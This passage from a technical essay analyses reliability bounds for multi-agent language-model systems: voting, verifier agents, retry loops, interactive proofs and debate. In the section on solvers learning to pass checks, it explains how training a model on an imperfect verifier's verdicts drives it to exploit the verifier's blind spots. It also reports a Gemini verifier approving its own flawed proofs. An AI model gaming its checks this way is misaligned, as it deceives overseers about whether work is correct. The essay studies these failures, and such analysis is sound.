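Every agent's instructions included a complete strategy for the puzzle, so the system did not have to work one out. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could follow these rules without error. They say they wanted to find out whether language models can carry out a long procedure reliably, and that a puzzle with a known solution is convenient for this.

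They also decided in advance that each step would be one move. Because the strategy fixes every position from the start, they knew the correct answer at each step and could measure p directly before the run. They concede that this may be harder for other problems. To calculate k for a new task, a developer needs a sample of steps with known correct answers, which are hardest to get on the tasks where users would most want a guarantee.

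Even the format check relied on some knowledge of the puzzle, since it rejected any position that did not contain each of the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once. It did not check whether the disks were in a legal order.

### When a step favours the wrong answer

The formula for the whole task multiplies the success probabilities of the steps, which seems to require that errors at different steps are independent. The *union bound* removes this requirement. It states that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, whatever their dependence. Let eᵢ be the probability that the vote at step i goes wrong when the agents receive the correct position. Any failed run has a first wrong step, so

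P(task correct) ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₛ).

In the example with p = 0.998 and k = 3, the sum is 0.0084. The bound is 99.156%, and assuming that the steps are independent raises it only to 99.160%.

The sum requires a valid error probability for every step, which an average value of p does not provide. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on one step in a hundred, and 99.9% of the time on the others. The average is still about 99.8%. But with k = 3, the vote is wrong on about one in 730 of the harder steps, and there are over 10,000 of those. The run would contain about 14 errors on average and would almost never succeed. Raising k to 6 solves the problem, because the correct answer is still the most likely one at every step.

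No value of k helps if the agents choose a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. Suppose that at one step they choose the correct answer with probability 0.4 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.6. At k = 3, the correct answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5³), or about 23%. At k = 8, this falls to about 4%. The task can't succeed more often than its worst step, however accurate the agents are on the other million steps.

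| Required lead k | Every step at 99.8% | 1% of steps at 90%, same average | One step at 40%, the rest at 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2% | below 0.001% | 23% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 20% | 16% |
| 6 | above 99.9% | 98% | 8% |
| 8 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 4% |

(Probability of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error. At the difficult steps, all wrong votes go to the same answer.)

Step 10,241 of the actual run came close to this. It took 18 votes to decide, far more than any other step. Disk 13 was alone on the second peg, and the correct move placed disk 2 on top of it. Meyerson and colleagues print an example of each of the three competing answers. Both wrong answers moved disk 13 to the third peg, where disk 2 was on top, because the agents read the list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be the top one. The format check accepted both answers, but a program that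 checked moves against the puzzle's rules would have rejected them.

The two wrong answers counted as different only because one put disk 13 at the bottom of the new stack and the other put it at the top. If these three were the only answers, the correct one had between eight and ten of the 18 votes when it won. If all the wrong votes had gone to one answer, the correct answer would not yet have had the lead it needed. The agents were therefore right only about half the time on this step, and the vote succeeded partly because agents that shared a misreading recorded it differently.

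The researchers also counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate and votes were independent, they would have expected one or two such steps in the whole run. The number was much higher when they allowed long responses, especially if software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Discarding both kinds of response hardly changed the average error rate, so the filter is useful mainly because it reduced the number of these steps. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were rare, but about 10% of them were wrong, compared with around one in a thousand shorter ones. The long responses often came from an agent that had misread the position and was reasoning in circles.

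A smaller test before the run had not detected the problem. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, found no step that it got wrong both times, and concluded that errors appeared sufficiently unrelated. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a shared error rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full task. It is also compatible with up to about 870 steps at which agents are right 40% of the time, because two runs both fail on such a step only 36% of the time. Just two such steps would reduce the probability of success to about 5% at k = 3. The errorless run is therefore better evidence than the smaller test that the puzzle has very few of these steps, though one success can't establish a 99% success rate.

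For tasks with harder steps, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions between votes or using different models. Rewording could help when the particular wording causes the error. This may have happened at step 10,241, where they found no obvious reason for the difficulty. Neither remedy would help if all the models lack a fact that the step requires.

### Combining guarantees on the parts

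Most systems have fewer parts than MAKER, and the parts are less alike. One agent might retrieve a document, another might extract a figure from it, and a third might do a calculation. A developer may know how often each part is correct without knowing whether the parts tend to fail on the same tasks.

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied this problem in 1935. If n parts are correct with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

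max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The lower limit is the union bound again, written in terms of success. Suppose two parts each fail on 10 tasks out of 100. Both are correct on 90 tasks if they fail on the same ones, and on 80 if their failures never overlap. If their failures were independent, both would be correct on 81 on average. The range widens as parts are added. With ten parts that are each right 95% of the time, all ten are correct between 50% and 95% of the time, and with twenty such parts the lower limit is zero.

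Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies this to software that combines the confidence scores of several components. No formula that uses only the components' separate probabilities of being correct can always give the probability that all of them are correct, because that also depends on how the components are related. A developer has to state how the components depend on one another or accept the lower limit on that probability.

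Koomullil proposes a framework that attaches proofs, checked in Lean, to the ordinary computations around a language model. The proofs do not cover the model's own judgements, which enter as named assumptions. One such assumption is that the system has split an answer correctly into separate claims. Another is that a confidence score for a reasoning step is no higher than the step's true probability of being correct. If a confidence score is too high, the proof is still valid but the combined guarantee may be false.

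A guarantee on a part also covers only what its author wrote down. In one of Koomullil's experiments, software required a proof that certain conditions held before an agent could change any files. The software blocked 67% of the unsafe actions introduced in the experiment, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but fell short of the 95% target set in advance. The log of missed actions showed which conditions would have to be extended to catch them.

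Assuming independence can also make a system appear safer than it is. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that must stop an agent from sending confidential information to an outside service. The agent's request depends on two earlier messages, which a classifier considers confidential with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. A program that checks each message separately against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.70. If the two were independent, it would be 0.59, so a program with a limit of 0.6 would allow the request if it assumed independence and block it if it used the worst case.

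With two messages, the worst case is a simple sum. In a longer run, the same uncertain fact may affect several later actions, and adding up every path would count it more than once. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore represent the run as logical rules and search for the highest risk that any joint distribution could produce, given the probability of each fact. The exact search grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they replace it with a faster calculation that considers the facts in pairs and never underestimates the worst case.

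The drawback is that the program will block some safe actions. The bound also depends on the error rates of the classifiers and other tools, which have to be measured in tests, and it assumes that an attacker can't change those rates. The method addresses security policies, but the same reasoning applies to a chain of agents in which any one error makes the answer wrong.

A developer who can measure more than the separate rates can do better than the worst case. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot told to visit three residents. The first layer of the proposed system checks the plan against the instructions and the rules of the home. The second checks whether the robot is permitted to act in its current surroundings, and the third monitors its movements. Each layer has a *contract*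 stating that, if certain assumptions hold, the layer guarantees a property with a given probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

If each contract holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, by the Fréchet bound. The *chain rule* of probability gives an exact figure:

P(all hold) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given the first two).

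This equation does not assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the earlier layers working. To use it, the developer has to measure how often the second layer works in runs where the first one worked, and likewise for each later layer. Bensalem and colleagues list obstacles to this. Each step of a run depends on earlier ones, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply. Multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. The developer also has to repeat the measurements whenever the underlying model changes.

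The paper offers another formula for when a developer knows how often each pair of layers fails together. It adds the three pairwise probabilities to the Fréchet lower limit, but the result is not a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers fail together on 10% of runs and never fail separately. The Fréchet limit is 70%, and the three pairs add 10 points each, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100% on the probability of safe operation. The true probability is 90%. Adding only two of the three pairwise probabilities would keep the bound valid.

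Layers that rely on the same language model may well fail together. This harms a chain less than a vote. A chain fails if any part does, so ten failures spoil only one answer if they all fall on the same task, rather than ten if they fall on different tasks. A vote can still give the right answer when errors are scattered, but it fails when they coincide. If a system votes at each step and then chains the results, the errors within each vote need to be spread out, but the final bound holds however the errors at different steps are related.

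### Executing a plan and finding one

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution*, following a plan, from *insight*, coming up with one. Their result on the Towers of Hanoi concerns execution only. A vote on plans would be harder to analyse, because two good plans may differ in every detail and exact matching would not count them as agreement. The number of steps is also unknown until someone has chosen a plan, and the agents' accuracy may vary greatly between kinds of step.

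A first attempt at this problem used multiplication. Some agents propose ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and further agents solve the smallest problems and combine the answers. With enough votes, agents built on GPT-4.1 mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. The agents did choose how to divide the work, but multiplication has well-known methods for doing so, and a calculator can check the result. The experiment doesn't show how well voting would work on a problem with no standard method.

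Failures of existing systems suggest that plans are a common source of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them on questions that required searching for information. The median run went wrong 18% of the way through, and the error became visible much later. In 56 of the runs the fault lay in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would have repeated it. Voting at each later step would have the same limitation, because agents can all be right about the next step of a faulty plan and still reach a wrong answer.

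A language model did the annotation and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records it completed, so these numbers are approximate. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often plans are faulty overall. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that correction could help at the point where such evidence appears.

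Splitting a task can make such evidence easier to use when the parts constrain one another. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, represent a task as a set of true-or-false claims and checks that each cover a few of them. One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in the third step. Suppose the agent responsible for the third step can't decide whether it is valid, but a separate check shows that the first three steps are inconsistent. If other agents have certified the first two steps, the third must contain the error, even though no agent found it directly.

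A check that passes is more informative than one that fails, because it certifies every step it covers. A failed check identifies the faulty step only if the other steps it covers are already known to be valid. If steps three and four are both undecided and the only check that covers them fails, exchanging more messages won't help the agents learn which is wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik adapt methods from the theory of error-correcting codes to predict what share of claims will stay undecided in a large random network. The prediction depends on how often agents abstain, checks produce no result and messages get lost. They also show how additional checks can break up small groups of undecided claims.

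The paper's theory assumes that an agent or check may fail to give an answer but never gives a wrong one. This reasonably describes a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time, but not a language model that confidently approves an invalid step. The paper leaves such errors, and failures shared by several agents, to future work. The results therefore show how far correct local checks can spread, but whether those checks are sound needs a separate argument.

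According to MAKER's formulas, steps should be as small as possible, but this may not apply when a later decision depends on many earlier ones. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested different ways of dividing a tax problem. The agents had to classify the goods in a cross-border sale, decide which country's rules applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions and determine whether the seller or the buyer owed the tax. Santos varied only how many agents shared the work, keeping the tools, the model and the required decisions the same. There was no voting, so the study measures the effect of splitting alone.

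A single agent working under a coordinating program was right 72% of the time, and five specialised agents were right 77%. Two intermediate arrangements both reached 83%. The single agent's first error tended to be in deciding which country's rules applied. With five agents, errors more often appeared in the last decision, which depends on all the others.

The study used only 40 invented cases, each run five times per arrangement, and the advantage over five agents did not meet the standard Santos had set beforehand. One of the intermediate arrangements was 6.5 points more accurate than a single uncoordinated agent allowed the same amount of text, but the uncertainty interval included zero. The results are compatible with an optimum between one agent and five, but also with no real difference beyond the amount of text the agents processed.

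Santos also deliberately introduced faults. All the arrangements coped with an agent timing out or a tool failing, because the system could detect the failure and try again. A single invented record in the correct format reduced accuracy in every arrangement, most of all where the work was divided among the most agents. MAKER's filter works because a confused agent often writes too much or makes formatting mistakes. The invented record showed no such signs, so catching it would have required checking its content.

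## Agents that check other agents' solutions

Catching an error in a correctly formatted answer requires checking the answer's content. In many multi-agent systems, another language model, the verifier, does this. One agent proposes a solution, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the first agent tries again, often with the verifier's objections added to its instructions, until the verifier accepts a solution or the system runs out of attempts.

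*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent checks another's work on tasks that follow an exact procedure, such as sorting a list or simulating a simple computer. An executor agent works through the task, and after each step a verifier agent looks for violated constraints and gives the state a penalty score. Depending on the score, a coordinator lets the executor continue, makes it retry or sends it back to an earlier state. The system makes several attempts in parallel, takes a majority vote on the results and has the verifier check the winner. It returns the winner if it passes and otherwise starts another round, up to K rounds. If no answer passes, it returns the one with the lowest penalty. On 86 kinds of task, average accuracy rose from 26.8% with ordinary instructions to 93.8% with PRIME.

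### The theorem on repeated checks

Xu and colleagues also state a theorem about the verifier. They assume that it detects a wrong solution with probability at least 1 − β and passes a correct one with probability at least 1 − α. Their β is therefore an upper limit on the false-accept rate f, and their α is an upper limit on 1 − c. (They call the first property completeness and the second soundness, the reverse of the standard usage.) The theorem is

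Pr[false accept] ≤ βᴷ.

In the proof, a wrong solution is accepted only if the verifier misses the error K times. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, so for β = 0.05 and K = 5 the bound is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

The probability that an accepted answer is wrong also depends on the base rate of wrong solutions, so even a valid bound of this kind would not give that probability. Repeated checks also reject more correct solutions, because a correct solution has to pass every check. If it passes each one with probability c = 0.99, it passes five independent checks about 95% of the time.

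A more serious problem is that the proof and the algorithm describe different procedures. In the proof, one solution has to pass all K checks. The algorithm checks a new answer once in each round and returns the first one that passes, so extra rounds make a false acceptance more likely. If the vote produces a wrong answer in all five rounds, then with f = 0.05 and independent checks, the probability that at least one of these answers passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

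### Blind spots that repeated checks share

A developer could fix this by running the verifier five times on each solution and accepting only those that pass every time. Even then, the figure of 3 in 10 million would hold only if all wrong solutions were equally easy to detect.

Let φ(y) be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular wrong solution y. The false-accept rate f is the average of φ(y) over the wrong solutions that the solver produces. If the verifier's runs on y are independent, it accepts y all K times with probability φ(y)ᴷ. The false-accept rate of the whole procedure is therefore

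E[φ(y)ᴷ] ≥ fᴷ,

and for K > 1 the two sides are equal only if φ(y) is the same for every wrong solution. Hard tasks affect a vote in the same way.

Suppose 1% of wrong solutions contain an error that the verifier never notices, and it accepts each of the others with probability 4.04% per check. In a single check, it accepts 5% of wrong solutions on average, since 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. After five checks, it has rejected nearly all the others, but the 1% have passed every check.

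| Number of checks | Every wrong solution passes at 5% | 1% always pass, same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

If one proposal in ten is correct, about 91% of the solutions that pass all five checks are correct, compared with 99.9997% under the theorem's assumption. In both cases, a developer who checks each test solution once will find that 5% of the wrong ones pass, so the test has to repeat the check on the same solutions. It also needs more than 100 wrong solutions, because a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no undetectable ones.

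Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, report results that allow a direct test of the theorem's reasoning. One of their benchmarks, Hard2Verify, contains 200 mathematical solutions written by language models. Experts marked the solutions step by step and found 163 invalid. A single check by OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini accepted 33.7% of the invalid solutions. If repeated checks were independent and all errors equally visible, 16 checks would all accept an invalid solution about 3 times in 100 million. But 17% of the invalid solutions passed all 16 checks. Another 51% failed all 16, so the repeated checks gave the same verdict every time on about two thirds of the invalid solutions.

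Using different verifiers can help if their blind spots differ. *Odds Law* extends its rule for a single check to a series, but the odds multiply at each check only if the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the solution is correct. The evidence on voting gives little reason to assume this independence, and it applies here because the models in Li and Hai's experiment were acting as verifiers.

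### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a system retries a question until its verifier accepts a solution, and that attempts are independent and each is correct with probability π. If the verifier accepts correct solutions with probability c and wrong ones with probability f, it accepts a share A = πc + (1 − π)f of all attempts. The system returns an answer on attempt t only if the verifier rejects the first t − 1 attempts and accepts the next. The probability of this is (1 − A)ᵗ⁻¹πc for a correct answer and (1 − A)ᵗ⁻¹(1 − π)f for a wrong one. The ratio of these probabilities does not depend on t, so an answer accepted on the twentieth attempt is exactly as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

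Retries raise *coverage*, the probability that the system returns an answer at all. With at most T attempts, coverage is 1 − (1 − A)ᵀ.

| Maximum attempts | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer | Correct share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 86% | 69% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 46% | 69% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 4% | 69% |

(π = 0.1, c = 0.99, f = 0.05.)

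This result applies to one question with a fixed π. Over a mixture of questions, retrying lowers the share of returned answers that are correct, because the easy questions soon get an answer and the later attempts go to the hard ones. Suppose the verifier is the same, but the solver is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per question, 94% of the returned answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every question gets an answer, but only 58% of the answers are correct.

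*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in models of the GPT-4o generation. The study used two sets of short programming exercises, each with an original set of tests and a much larger one. The original tests served as the verifier, and the larger test set showed whether an accepted program was correct. The researchers sampled at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on one set of exercises and 50 on the other.

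Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. A fixed test suite is an extreme case of a shared blind spot, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, and repeating the check won't catch the error.

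Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each wrong answer a penalty of r, and did not count the compute used. Returning an answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct exceeds r/(1 + r), which is 80% when r is 4. As attempts continued, the remaining exercises were harder and the accepted programs were worse. The best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

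People wrote the tests in that study, and the study did not establish how tests written by language models would perform. Language models wrote the checking programs in VerifierBench, and those programs also accepted some invalid solutions.

### A prover with no answer key

When a problem is unsolved, nobody can check a verifier's verdict against a known answer. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, ran a multi-agent system on an open question about error-correcting codes. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and mathematicians want to know what share of erasures the best code can withstand. They know only that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. A prover agent wrote attempted proofs, a coordinator selected those presented as complete, and three verifiers built on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to approve a proof unanimously.

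In three runs totaling 186 hours, 12 attempts reached the verifiers and none was approved. In 10 of those cases, the Claude verifier had returned an error or a response the software could not read, and the system recorded this as a rejection. It would have rejected a correct proof too, so the true-accept rate in those cases was zero. The results looked like those of a strict verifier, and the operators saw nothing unusual until they examined the logs.

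In three cases the Gemini verifier approved a proof that the GPT verifier rejected. All three proofs claimed that the answer is exactly 2/3, and the Gemini verifier called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". With the Gemini verifier alone, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. Xu, Zheng and Han credit the use of different models with preventing this, but acknowledge that a second opinion from the same model might also have helped. Ten of the 12 attempts came from a prover built on Gemini, so Gemini approved its own work in at least one of the three cases. No expert assessed the disputed proofs, and 12 related attempts on one problem are too few to estimate a false-accept rate.

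The same experiment shows why attempts in a real loop are not independent. The system kept a library of lemmas (intermediate results) for later attempts to use, extracted from both the proofs and the verifiers' reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One stated that a certain calculation gives 4/9, not 5/8. The verifier had written this to expose a mistake, but the library stored it as a result without the faulty premise it depended on. About 12% of the library's answers to provers cited at least one lemma of this kind. The researchers did not measure whether this led to further errors. Feedback can also help a solver, but once it affects later attempts, π and f may change between rounds and the retry formula no longer applies.

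### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Because repeated whole-proof checks gave weak results, Nie and colleagues divided the verifier's work between two agents. In their system, OSVerify, a proposer reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and lists possible errors. A validator, which sees the full proof, judges each listed error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any error reaches a set threshold.

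They compared this with a single check of the whole proof and with a vote among 16 such checks. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs and measured how many invalid ones it still accepted. Besides Hard2Verify, they used proofs for problems from the Putnam university competition and for research-level problems from a collection called First Proof. They deliberately chose fairly weak models to simulate working on problems at the limit of a verifier's ability.

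| Model and method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single check | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, vote of 16 | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, single check | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, vote of 16 | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

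(Share of invalid proofs accepted. A value of 100% means that the check rejected more than 5% of valid proofs, so only accepting everything met the limit.)

OSVerify was better than voting in every case, and the advantage remained when both methods used the same amount of text. But its error rates are still far higher than those in most claimed guarantees. If one research-level proof in ten is valid and OSVerify accepts 95% of the valid ones and 42% of the invalid ones, only a fifth of the proofs it accepts are valid. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify to reduce the number of invalid proofs that human experts have to read, and the experts make the final decision.

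The measured rates may also be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose each threshold using the same proofs they used to measure the result. The First Proof set has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. On the Putnam problems, the valid proofs were published solutions and the invalid ones came from language models. A validator trained on similar material could learn to recognise the style of a published solution, which might explain part of its large improvement on those problems. The improvement was much smaller on First Proof, which was not in the training data.

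The evidence for stronger models consists mainly of case studies. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. It also found expert-confirmed mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, though the main conclusions survived correction. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and is an author of the Manin proof, and these are chosen examples. The Manin case shows that repeated reviews by leading models can all miss the same error. The examples can't be used to estimate OSVerify's false-accept rate, because they would not include errors that OSVerify also missed.

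### When the solver learns to pass the check

A verifier's false-accept rate depends on which solver's mistakes it checks, so training the solver on the verifier's verdicts can raise that rate even if the verifier stays the same.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a developer keeps the solutions that the verifier accepts and trains the next version of the solver to produce solutions in the same proportions. Wrong solutions that pass easily are now more common among the wrong ones, because each kind was kept in proportion to φ(y). The new false-accept rate is

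f′ = E[φ(y)²] / E[φ(y)],

which is higher than f whenever some wrong solutions pass more easily than others. In the example with a 1% blind spot, the rate rises from 5% to 23% after one round of training, 87% after two and 99% after three.

The training does improve the solver. If 10% of its solutions were correct at the start, about 91% are correct after three rounds. But the verifier now accepts 99% of wrong solutions as well as 99% of correct ones, so its approval adds no information. A developer who still assumed that the verifier accepted only 5% of wrong solutions, as it did originally, would calculate that 99.5% of accepted solutions are correct, when the true figure is 91%.

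Real training can go further than this, because a solver may discover kinds of wrong solution that the original never produced. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. PRIME faces this risk because part of its executor's training reward comes from the verifier's score. After such training, the false-accept rate has to be measured again on the new solver's mistakes, using answers that do not come from the same verifier. This would be unnecessary for a check whose error bound holds for every possible solver.

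Retrying with feedback has a similar effect on a single solution, since the solver keeps revising it until the checker reports no more problems. Liu describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and another model reviewed. OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof again.

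### When finding an error is easier than avoiding one

Developers can reply that verifiers are improving, and that finding an error is often easier than producing a solution without one. Checking is clearly easier for some tasks. Factoring a large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. A verifier also has an advantage when it has information or tools that the solver lacked, for example if it can run a program that the solver only wrote. Checking has less of an advantage over solving when the question is how many primes there are up to 181. An answer of 43 includes no steps to inspect, so the simplest way to check it is to count again.

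Checking a long proof is easier when the verifier knows where to look. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on two tasks using the First Proof problems. When it judged whole proofs, it ranked an invalid proof as more suspicious than a valid one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it judged specific proposed errors, it ranked a serious one above a non-serious one 90% of the time. A rejection that names an error therefore gives another agent or a person something definite to confirm, while an acceptance means only that the verifier found no error.

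Improving a validator's judgement doesn't help it catch errors that the proposer never raises. The validator built on gpt-oss-120b had already reached this limit on Hard2Verify. It confirmed a serious error in nearly every invalid proof for which the proposer had found one, yet about 15% of the invalid proofs still passed. When Nie and colleagues replaced the proposer with a method that checks a proof in self-contained blocks, the share that passed fell to about 6%. The model had therefore been capable of finding the additional errors that the original search missed.

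## Interactive proofs and debate

Repeating a language model's check helps little if some wrong solutions pass nearly every time. A verifier can avoid this problem by making its own random choices, provided that every wrong solution fails for a known share of them. The error bound then comes from the verifier's randomness and holds whatever the solver does.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds described such a check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a solver receives two matrices, written here with semicolons between rows,

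A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 3],

and returns C = [4 6; 10 13] as their product. The last entry should be 12. Instead of computing AB, the verifier draws a vector t whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether A(Bt) equals Ct.

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fail |
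| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fail |

Two of the four vectors expose the error. A solver can't improve its chances by adding a second error that cancels the first. If it also changed the 10 to a 9, the vector (1, 1) would no longer expose the mistake, but (1, 0) would.

Zhang and colleagues give the general argument. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With every other entry of the random 0/1 vector t held fixed, changing the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dt by that nonzero amount, so the j-th entry can't be zero both times. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. With a fresh vector in each round, it passes r rounds with probability at most 2⁻ʳ, below one in a million for r = 20. A correct product always passes. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications,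 while the standard method of computing the product takes a billion.

Freivalds' check therefore lacks the blind spots of language-model verifiers. Sixteen rounds accept a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 65,536, whereas 17% of invalid proofs passed all 16 of GPT-5 mini's checks. Asking the solver the same question k times has the same weakness as those verifiers, because the randomness comes from the model and nothing guarantees that it will expose an error.

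The bound requires the solver to commit to C before the verifier draws t. A solver that knew t would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C. The verifier's arithmetic must also be exact.

### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in the 1980s to study what a verifier can learn by asking questions, which Freivalds' verifier never has to do. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover who sees a difference always answers correctly, but if the balls are identical, the prover can only guess and is right half the time. After 20 correct answers in a row, the verifier has good grounds to accept the claim, even without being able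 to see the colours.

*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the classical definition of an interactive proof. The prover has unlimited time, while the verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the claim. Completeness and soundness may each fail only with a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

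A proof can also be written so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits of it. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, explains that one such reading has a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition reduces as in Freivalds' check.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes an extension of interactive proofs to two provers, whom the verifier questions separately. This allows a polynomial-time verifier to check even exponentially long computations. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. Unlike a vote, this kind of multi-agent guarantee does not require the agents' errors to be independent.

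### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train language models to act as the prover for a fixed, hand-written verifier. Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, the model supplies the numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

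Amit and colleagues define a model's *verifiability* as the probability that the verifier accepts when the model answers a randomly drawn question. This is an average, so a model with high verifiability may still fail on a particular question. Because the verifier's soundness holds for every question, the user will see that the model has failed.

They trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

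| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Nearly all of the answers from the model trained on plain examples were correct, but it could prove only about three fifths of them. Training the solver on this verifier's verdicts is safe because the bound holds for every possible prover.

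Amit and colleagues also prove that training on valid proofs eventually produces a model that can prove nearly all its answers. Their result assumes that the probability of reproducing the example proofs is a concave function of the model's parameters, which means training can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this kind of condition. If training fails, the user gets fewer proofs, but the soundness bound does not change. A more practical limit is that each new kind of question needs its own verifier and, with their methods, its own trained model.

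*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, which extends the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a checking program. The paper models prover and verifier as players in a game and analyzes when an equilibrium of that game is a valid proof system. But a developer still has to show that training has reached such an equilibrium, and tests cover only the provers used in them.

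### Debate before a human judge

Some questions, such as whether a study has a serious methodological flaw, depend on human judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent this judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. They point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult an oracle, and they solve this problem by having two provers compete.

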